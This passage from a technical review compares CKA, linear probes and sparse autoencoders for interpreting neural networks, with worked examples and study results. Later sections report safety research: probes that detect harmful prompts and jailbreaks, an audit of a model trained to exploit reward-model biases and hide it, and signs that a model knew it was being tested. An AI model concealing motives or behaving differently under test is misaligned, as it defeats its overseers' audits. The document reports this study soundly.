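With ten directions and 1,000 inputs, a perfect copy has a CKA score of at most 0.1. With 100,000 inputs, the limit falls to 0.01, so collecting more data makes the score more misleading.

The limiting value depends only on X, so strong noise moves the score towards it whatever else Y contains. A score that starts above the limit falls, as it does for a perfect copy. A score that starts below it rises, which is consistent with the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where noise raised ordinary CKA.

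Qian and Pehlevan solved this by using linear regression to predict the original network's activations, X, from the noisy network's activations, Y. Y still contains everything in X, so the regression predicts X perfectly however strong the noise is. Predicting Y from X explains only k/n of the variance, because X contains no information about the noise. Running the regression in both directions therefore shows whether one network contains a hidden copy of the other's activations or the two really differ. As with a probe, the researcher has to measure the regression's accuracy on new inputs.

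### Inputs that are alike to begin with

Two nearly identical photographs will have similar activations in almost any network, including an untrained one. If a dataset contains many such pairs, the Gram matrices of two networks will agree on those pairs even if the networks have learned nothing in common.

Let M be a Gram matrix computed from the raw inputs, such as the pixels. Suppose two layers each have a CKA of 0.7 with the raw inputs and are otherwise unrelated. Their CKA with each other will be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Cui and colleagues proposed a correction in 2022, which Gröger and colleagues describe as using regression to remove the effects of shared input statistics. For each layer, one predicts the entries of the centered Gram matrix from those of M, subtracts the prediction, and compares what remains. In terms of the original scores, this gives

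corrected CKA = (CKA(K, L) − CKA(K, M) × CKA(L, M)) / √((1 − CKA(K, M)²)(1 − CKA(L, M)²))

The unrelated layers now score 0. If their raw CKA had been 0.6 instead of 0.49, the corrected score would be 0.22.

Whether to apply this correction depends on the question. Someone asking whether two networks learned the same thing would want to remove similarity that was already in the pixels. But a network might keep similar pictures close together because doing so helps with its task, and the correction removes that too. Comparing the networks with untrained copies of themselves is a useful second check.

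Shuffling the inputs reveals inflation from wide layers, but not similarity that comes from the pixels. Shuffling breaks the match between the two networks' inputs, so the shuffled scores are low and the similarity from the pixels looks like a real finding.

### The convergence claim against a chance baseline

Gröger and colleagues turned shuffling into a general method that works with any similarity score. They shuffle the rows of one representation 200 times, compute the score each time, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

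(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

If τ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.

CKA can also mislead when researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score, as they often do. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 chances to find a high score by luck. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the highest CKA score rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair of layers separately didn't fix this. The solution is to shuffle the inputs repeatedly, each time in the same way for all the layers of one model, and use the highest score from each shuffle to set the threshold.

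They applied this to the claim that models converge on a shared representation as they become more capable. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so both biases would make them appear to converge. They tested 204 pairings of a language model with an image model, using 1,024 pictures with captions.

| Measure | Correlation with the language model's capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
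| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Calibrated CKA showed no systematic increase with model size. Most of the apparent trend in CKA came from width and depth, though a correlation of 0.45 isn't zero.

The nearest-neighbour result survived calibration because its chance level is tiny and doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbours per input among 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers share 10/1,023 of their neighbours on average, or about 1%. More capable language models do share more nearest neighbours with image models, but the distances to those neighbours don't match. When Gröger and colleagues used CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between close neighbours, no similarity remained after calibration. Results for video models were similar overall, although the nearest-neighbour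 trend appeared only with the larger ones.

This weakens the original argument by Huh and colleagues less than it might appear to, because their main evidence was a nearest-neighbour measure. It does undermine later work that reported convergence in CKA and similar scores. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker claim, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, but leave open why models would do so without agreeing on the overall arrangement. They also note that their method assumes the inputs are interchangeable, so if a dataset has several pictures of the same object, the shuffling has to preserve those groups.

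Calibration gives the score a meaningful zero, but it doesn't correct the underestimate that comes from recording too few neurons.

### A distance instead of a ratio

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be free of bias when both inputs and neurons are samples. They study a related quantity, the centered kernel distance (CKD), that avoids the problem:

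CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

Here each Gram matrix is first divided by the number of neurons used to compute it. CKA measures the angle between two centered Gram matrices, and CKD measures the distance between them. CKD² combines three terms without dividing them or taking a square root, so a researcher can correct each term for repeated inputs and neurons and get a result that is right on average.

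The main theorem limits how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. With m inputs and q_A and q_B neurons, let ε = 1/m + 1/q_A + 1/q_B. Then

variance of the estimate < C × (CKD² × ε + ε²)

The dimension of the inputs doesn't appear in ε. Unlike in many related problems, complex photographs therefore don't require exponentially more data than simple patterns. The bound is also tighter for more similar representations.

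The formula gives an ε of 0.03 for 100 pictures and 100 neurons from each brain. Showing 10,000 pictures to the same neurons lowers ε only to 0.02, while using 300 pictures and 300 neurons from each brain lowers it to 0.01. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal, and their tests on artificial networks and monkey recordings support this.

The guarantee assumes that the inputs and neurons are independent random samples, which is rarely quite true of neurons recorded by electrodes in a brain. It also gives the rate at which the error shrinks but not its size, because the theorem doesn't give a usable value for C. To get error bars, Xiong and colleagues suggest repeatedly resampling both inputs and neurons. This becomes unreliable when the distance is close to zero, so testing whether two representations are identical requires another method, such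 as shuffling.

CKD is also sensitive to scale, which CKA was designed to ignore. For the three photographs in the previous section, the uncorrected CKD² between layers A and B is 2.5. Multiplying every activation in layer A by 10 raises it to 24,109, while CKA stays at 0.95. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that CKD is a better measure than CKA, and they advise using several measures together. CKD wouldn't fix the problem of the outlying dog either, since a few inputs with very large activations can dominate the distance between Gram matrices as easily as the angle between them.

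## Can the three tools disagree about the same representation?

Yes, and four sentences are enough to make it happen. Suppose two sentences are in English and two in French, with one cheerful and one sad sentence in each language. Let a be +1 for English and −1 for French, and let b be +1 for cheerful and −1 for sad. Three invented layers represent the sentences with two activations each:

| Sentence | a | b | Layer A: (3a, b) | Layer B: (a, 3b) | Layer C: (3a, 0) |
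|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What a lovely day." | +1 | +1 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 0) |
| "I miss her." | +1 | −1 | (3, −1) | (1, −3) | (3, 0) |
| "Quelle belle journée." | −1 | +1 | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−3, 0) |
| "Elle me manque." | −1 | −1 | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) | (−3, 0) |

A and B both contain language and mood. In A, language has nine times the variance of mood, and in B the ratio is reversed. C is a copy of A without mood.

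### Probes and CKA on the four sentences

A linear probe can read language from the sign of the first activation in all three layers. In A and B, it can also read mood without error from the sign of the second activation. In C, the cheerful and sad English sentences have identical activations, as do the two French ones, so no mood probe can do better than 50% accuracy.

Going by the probes, B is as good as A, and C is missing something. CKA gives nearly the opposite impression. Every activation already averages zero, and the language and mood columns are at right angles, so only matching columns contribute:

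‖BᵀA‖² = 12² + 12² = 288

‖AᵀA‖² = ‖BᵀB‖² = 36² + 4² = 1312

CKA(A, B) = 288 / 1312 ≈ 0.22

For A and C, only language contributes to the numerator:

CKA(A, C) = 36² / (√1312 × 36) ≈ 0.99

CKA depends on the squares of the variances, so language counts 81 times as much as mood in A, and deleting mood hardly lowers the score. If the 3s in the example were 10s, CKA would be 0.02 for A and B and 0.99995 for A and C. The probes' results would stay the same.

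A and B differ only by a rescaling of each neuron, which the next layer's weights could undo, so the difference needn't affect what a network can compute. Copying neurons can also lower CKA without changing what the network computes. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove this for RSA, the similar method from neuroscience, in *Contravariance Theory*. They copy one neuron many times and split its outgoing weights among the copies, which preserves the network's function but keeps its RSA score with the original well below 1. In the example, replacing A's mood neuron with 81 copies would lower A's CKA with its original version from 1 to 0.22.

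Scale can affect probes too. If each activation also contained random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a mood probe would be right about 84% of the time on A and 99.9% on B. A probe's accuracy depends on how strong a property is relative to the noise around it, whereas CKA depends on how strong the property is relative to everything else in the layer.

### One layer, several dictionaries

Suppose we fit an idealised SAE to A. Its shared offset stays at the average, (0, 0), and its latents always take the best strengths. Each sentence's activations have a squared length of 3² + 1² = 10, so the total to explain across the four sentences is 40.

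| Budget | Directions | How it rebuilds (3, 1) | Explained variance | What the latents respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 latents, 1 active | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) | 36/40 = 90% | English, French |
| 4 latents, 1 active | (3, 1)/√10, (3, −1)/√10, (−3, 1)/√10, (−3, −1)/√10 | √10 × (3, 1)/√10 | 100% | Cheerful English, sad English, cheerful French, sad French |
| 4 latents, 2 active | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 100% | English, French, cheerful, sad |

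With the smallest budget, the SAE's reconstruction of A is exactly C. It explains a respectable 90% of the variance, but the missing 10% is all mood. The same SAE fitted to B would keep mood and lose language.

The second dictionary loses no information, but it has no latent for mood. A sparse probe that uses only the "cheerful English" latent gets three of the four moods right, because it classifies the cheerful French sentence as sad. With both "cheerful" latents, it gets all four right.

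At that budget, the SAE could learn the third dictionary, which most people would hope to find, but it could also learn the second, or the third with all four directions turned by any angle. Each would rebuild A perfectly, so reconstruction error is the same for all of them. A penalty on the strengths would favour the second dictionary, where they add up to √10, or about 3.16, instead of 4. Whether the SAE has a mood latent therefore depends partly on its budget and its loss.

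The number of latents in an SAE and the number active at once also affect comparisons between layers. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that two representations can be similar overall but contain different features, or contain related features without being similar overall. One of their methods trains a separate SAE for each layer and pairs latents that respond to the same images. With four latents and two active, this method could match A and B perfectly, since both layers can have a latent for each language and each mood. With two latents and one active, A's latents would respond to language and B's to mood, so none would match.

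### CKA as an average over probes

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that linear CKA is itself a comparison of probes, averaged over a very large set of tasks. The argument has five steps:

1. Choose a task by giving every input a target number. The targets form a list z, with +1 for cheerful and −1 for sad, for example.
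2. For a centered layer X with n inputs, find the weights w that maximize (1/n) z · (Xw) − ½‖w‖². The first term rewards outputs that match the targets, and the second penalizes large weights. The solution is w = Xᵀz/n, so the outputs are Kz/n, where K is the layer's Gram matrix.
3. Do the same for the other layer, with Gram matrix L. The agreement between the layers on this task is the dot product of their outputs, zᵀKLz/n².
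4. Average over random tasks in which the targets are independent of one another and have a variance of 1. The product of two different inputs' targets then averages zero, which leaves Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ/n².
5. Divide by the square root of the product of the two layers' average agreements with themselves. The result is CKA.

The four sentences can be labelled with +1 and −1 in 16 ways, few enough to list. The table leaves out the factor of 1/n², which cancels in step 5.

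| Labelling | Number of labellings | A with itself | A with B | A with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By language | 2 | 5184 | 576 | 5184 |
| By mood | 2 | 64 | 576 | 0 |
| One sentence against the other three | 8 | 1312 | 288 | 1296 |
| Cheerful English and sad French against the rest | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four the same | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 16 | 1312 | 288 | 1296 |

The averages are the same numbers as in the CKA calculation. The agreement between A and C on mood is zero, but this barely lowers the average, because even A's agreement with itself on mood is only 64. That number is small because of the weight penalty. Training an ordinary probe would increase the weight on a small activation until the outputs fitted the labels, but here the penalty discourages large weights, so the outputs for A are ±36 for language and ±4 for mood before dividing by n.

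The average also hides how well A and B agree. Their outputs are exactly proportional on language and on mood, so each of these labellings would score 1 if normalized separately. The labellings that single out one sentence make up half the table, though few researchers would care about them. They would score 0.22, because A's outputs follow mainly language and B's mainly mood.

With real data, independent targets mean that two nearly identical photographs are as likely to get opposite labels as matching ones, which is seldom true of a task anyone wants solved. Harvey and colleagues show how to relax this assumption and give formulas for the best and worst agreement on any single task. The worst case is of little use for centered data, since agreement is always zero when every input has the same label. Comparing networks on a fixed set of relevant tasks, as they suggest, seems more useful.

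The similarity score depends on the penalty in step 2. Penalizing the size of the outputs instead of the size of the weights gives the average squared correlation from CCA, which is 1 for A and B. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that a suitably regularized form of CCA moves smoothly between that score and linear CKA.

Harvey and colleagues also prove that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably scaled representations is small, the average difference between their probes' outputs is small too. When the representations differ in many directions, however, the average difference can be small even though the Procrustes distance is large. This fits the BERT experiment by Ding and colleagues, where the Procrustes distance detected deleted components earlier than CKA did.

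### Disagreements in real networks

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a real case resembling A and B. It compares networks that predict the behaviour of atoms in materials. Two of them, MACE and ORB v2, had a CKA below 0.4 at their final layers, yet linear probes predicted some geometric properties about equally well from both.

Large language models can resemble A and C, but with a much more extreme imbalance. Many contain massive activations, which are huge values in a few positions of the activation list at a few tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these values cause a single principal component to account for about 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. They fitted SAEs to this layer, as well as probes that classified the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news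 articles and the emotion in short texts.

| Input to the probe | Average accuracy over four datasets |
|---|---|
| All activations | 86.20% |
| All activations except the largest component | 86.27% |
| The largest component alone | 38.72% |
| The 20 most informative SAE latents | 78.92% |

The component that makes up nearly all the variance is almost useless for these tasks. Only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside it, so the SAEs could miss 33% of that remainder and still explain 99.96% of the total. Delisle and Tan didn't compute CKA, but the formula for deleted components gives a score above 0.99999 between the layer's token activations and a version that keeps only the largest component.

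The component is still important to the model. When Delisle and Tan replaced it with its average, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to a random direction had almost no effect. Massive activations help direct attention to particular tokens, so the model can depend on them heavily even though they contain little information about a text's topic or mood.

Better reconstruction didn't improve the probes much either. The team removed the largest component before training a new SAE and added it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside the component by 33.9%, but the accuracy of probes on 20 latents rose only from 78.92% to 79.30%.

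The problem of equally good dictionaries also appeared in GPT-2, where only 6.4% of the 50 latents with the largest effects on the model's predictions had a close match in an SAE trained from a different seed. Adding a penalty on the latents' strengths raised this to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The penalty determined which dictionary the SAE learned but, as with the four sentences, it doesn't necessarily favour latents that separate the properties a researcher has in mind.

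In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues studied seven frozen audio encoders, networks that turn sound into activations for tasks such as recognising music or emotion. They argue that a linear probe can show that a representation works, but not whether its evidence is concentrated in a few interpretable features or survives a change in the sound. In one encoder, CLAP-HTSAT, about eight SAE latents on average contained most of the evidence for a label. Speech encoders spread the evidence over more latents, which were also more polysemantic. When they corrupted the sound, the activations of the speech encoder Whisper-S kept much the same overall direction, but the latents that mattered to its classifier stopped activating, and its score fell more than any other encoder's.

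All three tools can also show two layers as equivalent when their neurons work quite differently. Rotating layer A by 45 degrees gives two neurons that each mix language and mood. The probes remain perfectly accurate, the CKA with the original A is 1, and an SAE can learn the same dictionary with its directions rotated.

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, adding a term to the loss that pushed neurons to specialize in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and the networks' CKA similarity to ordinary networks was 0.976. On heavily blurred digits, though, the specialized networks were right 28.2% of the time and the ordinary ones 31.8%.

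## Which tool does better on practical tasks?

The better tool depends on whether the user already knows which concept to look for. If they do, and have some labelled examples, an ordinary probe usually does at least as well as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The case for SAEs is stronger when the concept is unknown, although a newer method that describes activations in words did better in one such test.

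CKA isn't suited to these tasks because it measures how similar two representations are and doesn't identify the concepts in them. A CKA score of 0.8 can't be used to flag a harmful request, steer a model or help explain why a model gave a strange answer.

### Probes on latents and probes on activations

An SAE could help a probe even though its latents contain only information already in the activations. If a few latents match the concept, a probe on those latents has far fewer weights to fit than a probe on thousands of activations, so it might need fewer examples and learn fewer accidental correlations.

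Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text through an SAE, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

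For each task, the team chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this once with only the ordinary methods available and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores measures what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes as an option.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight drop in the average score |
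| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels corrupted | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

One of the failures under distribution shift has a clear cause. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English test sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. The latent was most active on the English phrase and didn't respond to the French one at all, so it detected some English words more than the concept of a living room.

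SAE probes looked more promising when they used the whole text. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that they had a slight advantage when they used each latent's highest activation across all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. But the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. After the team added attention probes, which combine activations from all tokens, to the ordinary methods, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

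Other researchers have reported better results for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that one such study compared SAE probes that used many tokens with ordinary probes that used only one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, cautions that this difference in pooling may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also used different latents, classifiers and baselines.

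### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training set, and others looked harmful but weren't.

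A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations was almost perfect, even on prompts unlike those in the training set. The best single SAE latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents came close to perfect on prompts like those in the training set, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected them to lose less. Further training of the SAEs on real chat responses improved the results, but the linear probe still did better.

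The SAEs did help the team clean its data. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, and one of the latents that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a correction that the SAE had helped the team make.

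The team then made SAE research a lower priority, which *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of the pessimism that followed such results. The probing experiment was only part of the reason. Other groups had reported poor results on steering models and removing knowledge from them, researchers had found problems such as absorption, and convincing successes were rare. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

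These results don't establish that the SAEs missed the model's own features. "Harmful intent", as the people labelling the prompts understood it, may not be a single feature of the model. A linear probe can match the labels by mixing hundreds of features, far more than a probe on five latents can use. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a small advantage. Whatever the cause, the results support using probes on activations to build a detector, as Google does in its deployed monitors for Gemini.

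### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering in *AxBench*. They drew lists of 500 concepts from the automated labels of SAE latents for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they used language models to produce 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept, and about 72 test texts. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense.

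For steering, each method pushed the model towards a concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. A language model then gave the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any of the three was 0. A fluent response that follows the instruction perfectly but includes the concept only partly gets 3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. One that ignores the concept gets nothing.

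| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its automated label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not applicable | 0.615 |

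Much of the SAE's poor detection score comes from bad labels. If a latent's label is wrong, texts written to match the label won't activate it. Choosing the latent using labelled texts rather than its own label raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but anyone who has labelled texts could also fit a probe. Such texts cost less than a hundredth of a cent each in this experiment. The score of 0.914 for word counts suggests the detection test was fairly easy, so the results may not apply to subtler concepts such as deception.

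The linear probe was nearly the best detector and one of the worst methods for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose activation 1 is the concept's strength plus some unrelated background signal, and activation 2 is only that background. The best detector subtracts activation 2 from activation 1, which cancels the background. But steering along that direction also lowers activation 2, which has nothing to do with the concept. If the background is equally strong on average with and without the concept, steering along the difference of means changes only activation 1.

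Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to Stack Exchange posts. They discarded rare tags and latents with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. When they tuned the steering strength for each match, SAE steering scored about as well on several topics as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting.

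That comparison favours the SAE, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which it had a good latent, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's original list. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler. The experiment is good evidence that well-chosen latents can steer a model, but much weaker evidence that an SAE will have a suitable latent for whatever concept someone needs.

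### Searching for unknown concepts

In detection and steering, someone chooses the concept first. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the goal is to discover the concept. For example, a researcher who wants to find out which features of a headline attract readers can't begin by fitting a probe for the right feature, because nobody knows what to label, but an SAE provides thousands of candidates.

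Peng and colleagues' main example is a method that Movva and others published in 2025:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes for the whole text, and fit an SAE to the embeddings.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome, such as how many readers a headline attracted.
3. Have a language model label those latents.
4. Treat each label as a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks", and test it by labelling texts for that concept directly.

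This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, counting phrases or using topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva is a lead author of both the method and the position paper, so these results aren't independent support for the paper's position.

The fourth step limits the harm from unreliable latents. A latent for protests that misses half the headlines about them would make a poor detector, but it could still suggest the right hypothesis. The test has to use new texts, because about 500 of 10,000 irrelevant latents would pass by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Testing can't recover a concept for which the SAE has no latent.

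Researchers have used similar methods to compare models and to examine training data. One comparison found that the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was better than the 7-billion version at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another project examined human judgements of chatbot responses, which developers use in training, and found that people often preferred toxic responses. These findings are about texts, including texts that models wrote, so they can be correct even if the latents don't match anything the model uses.

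Peng and colleagues' other main example concerns a model's internal computation. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Using a method closely related to the SAE, they found a latent for "rabbit" that was active before the model began the second line, and experiments that changed the activations confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

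Kantamneni and colleagues tested the claim about discovery more strictly, because they also looked for simpler ways to make the same discoveries. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent was active on sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labeled "grammatical". The team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from the original label in 25% of cases. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, a latent for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space.

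The team then found both flaws with ordinary logistic regression. To find the second flaw, they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it scored punctuation highest. SAEs had led the team to both flaws but weren't necessary for finding them. SAEs may have an advantage when a dataset has several flaws, because they can list separately the parts that a probe combines into one direction to predict the label.

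### Latents in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic uses SAE latents to investigate its own models. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers find a transcript in which a model did something concerning and look for important latents active in it. They can then use those latents to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arose.

Der and colleagues criticize this procedure because ordinary SAEs work on one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of latent activations to read. They add that many of the latents are "boring" for a safety researcher because they concern syntax or particular words.

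*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the model, and trains the SAE on the averages. Nothing else in the method has to change. One version has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active on average. At that sparsity, an ordinary SAE gives 64,000 latent activations for a 500-token answer, while the turn-averaged SAE gives 128.

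In one example, a user asked Qwen-2.5-7B for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE's most active latent concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

Der and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two types of SAE. Given the latents active on a turn, it had to pick that turn out of ten. It was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often correspond to specific words in the text. But when asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time.

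These results are preliminary, and the second measures a language model's preference, so it doesn't show that auditors would find more problems. Averaging also dilutes brief signals, which is why Google's averaged probe missed attacks in very long prompts. A turn-averaged SAE is therefore better for describing the general character of an answer than for finding a single suspicious step.

### Describing activations in words

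Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace an SAE's list of latents with a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector (one token's list of activations) and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from those paragraphs alone. Both copies are trained to reduce the squared reconstruction error, as an SAE is.

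The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same vector and receives a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. The trained NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or readable. The team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 to make the text readable. In early experiments without this step, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The team also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

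NLAs helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The team suspected a flaw in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

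### The auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits were reward-model biases.

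In an earlier version of this test, agents with an SAE could succeed only when the SAE's training data included the documents about the fictional study. The SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search that data. For the new comparison, the team trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the model's training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for reward-model bias in general.

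However, both parts of the NLA began as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights, unlike the SAE's, already contained some knowledge of the fictional study. Any auditor with access to a model's weights could use the same advantage, but it leaves unclear how much of the NLA's output came from the activations and how much from that prior knowledge. Explanations from an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which is some evidence that the activations mattered. The team had also chosen the successful layer because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, a clue that someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

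NLAs mostly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause. They didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fictional study, text search worked well alone and NLAs added nothing.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For the couplet about the carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, another named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

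Claims about the model's reasoning matter most in an audit, but they are harder to check than claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself. An SAE latent's label may also be wrong, but a researcher can test it on thousands of texts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested one type of claim indirectly. They counted how often the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on its chat service. When the team rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven. These results suggest that the descriptions reflect something real, but they don't show that 26% is an accurate estimate of how often the model knew.

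NLAs also take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation vector, so using it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and SAEs are much more practical for monitoring large amounts of text.

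## Why are these tools applied after training?

Nearly all the experiments described so far used models that had finished training, but the formulas don't require this. Probes, SAEs and CKA all work on a matrix of activations, which a network produces at any stage of training.

"Using a tool during training" can mean three different things:

| Practice | What the researcher does | Effect on the model |
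|---|---|---|
| Reading checkpoints | Saves copies of the weights partway through training and applies the tool to each copy | None |
| Using the score as a target | Adds the tool's score to the loss that training minimizes | Changes what the model learns |
| Building in structure | Designs the model so that its outputs depend on chosen parts, such as labelled concepts | Changes both the design and what the model learns |

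If researchers only read a model's checkpoints, they don't change how the model turns out. The usual reasons for waiting until training ends apply much more to some of these practices and tools than to others.

### Activations move as the model learns

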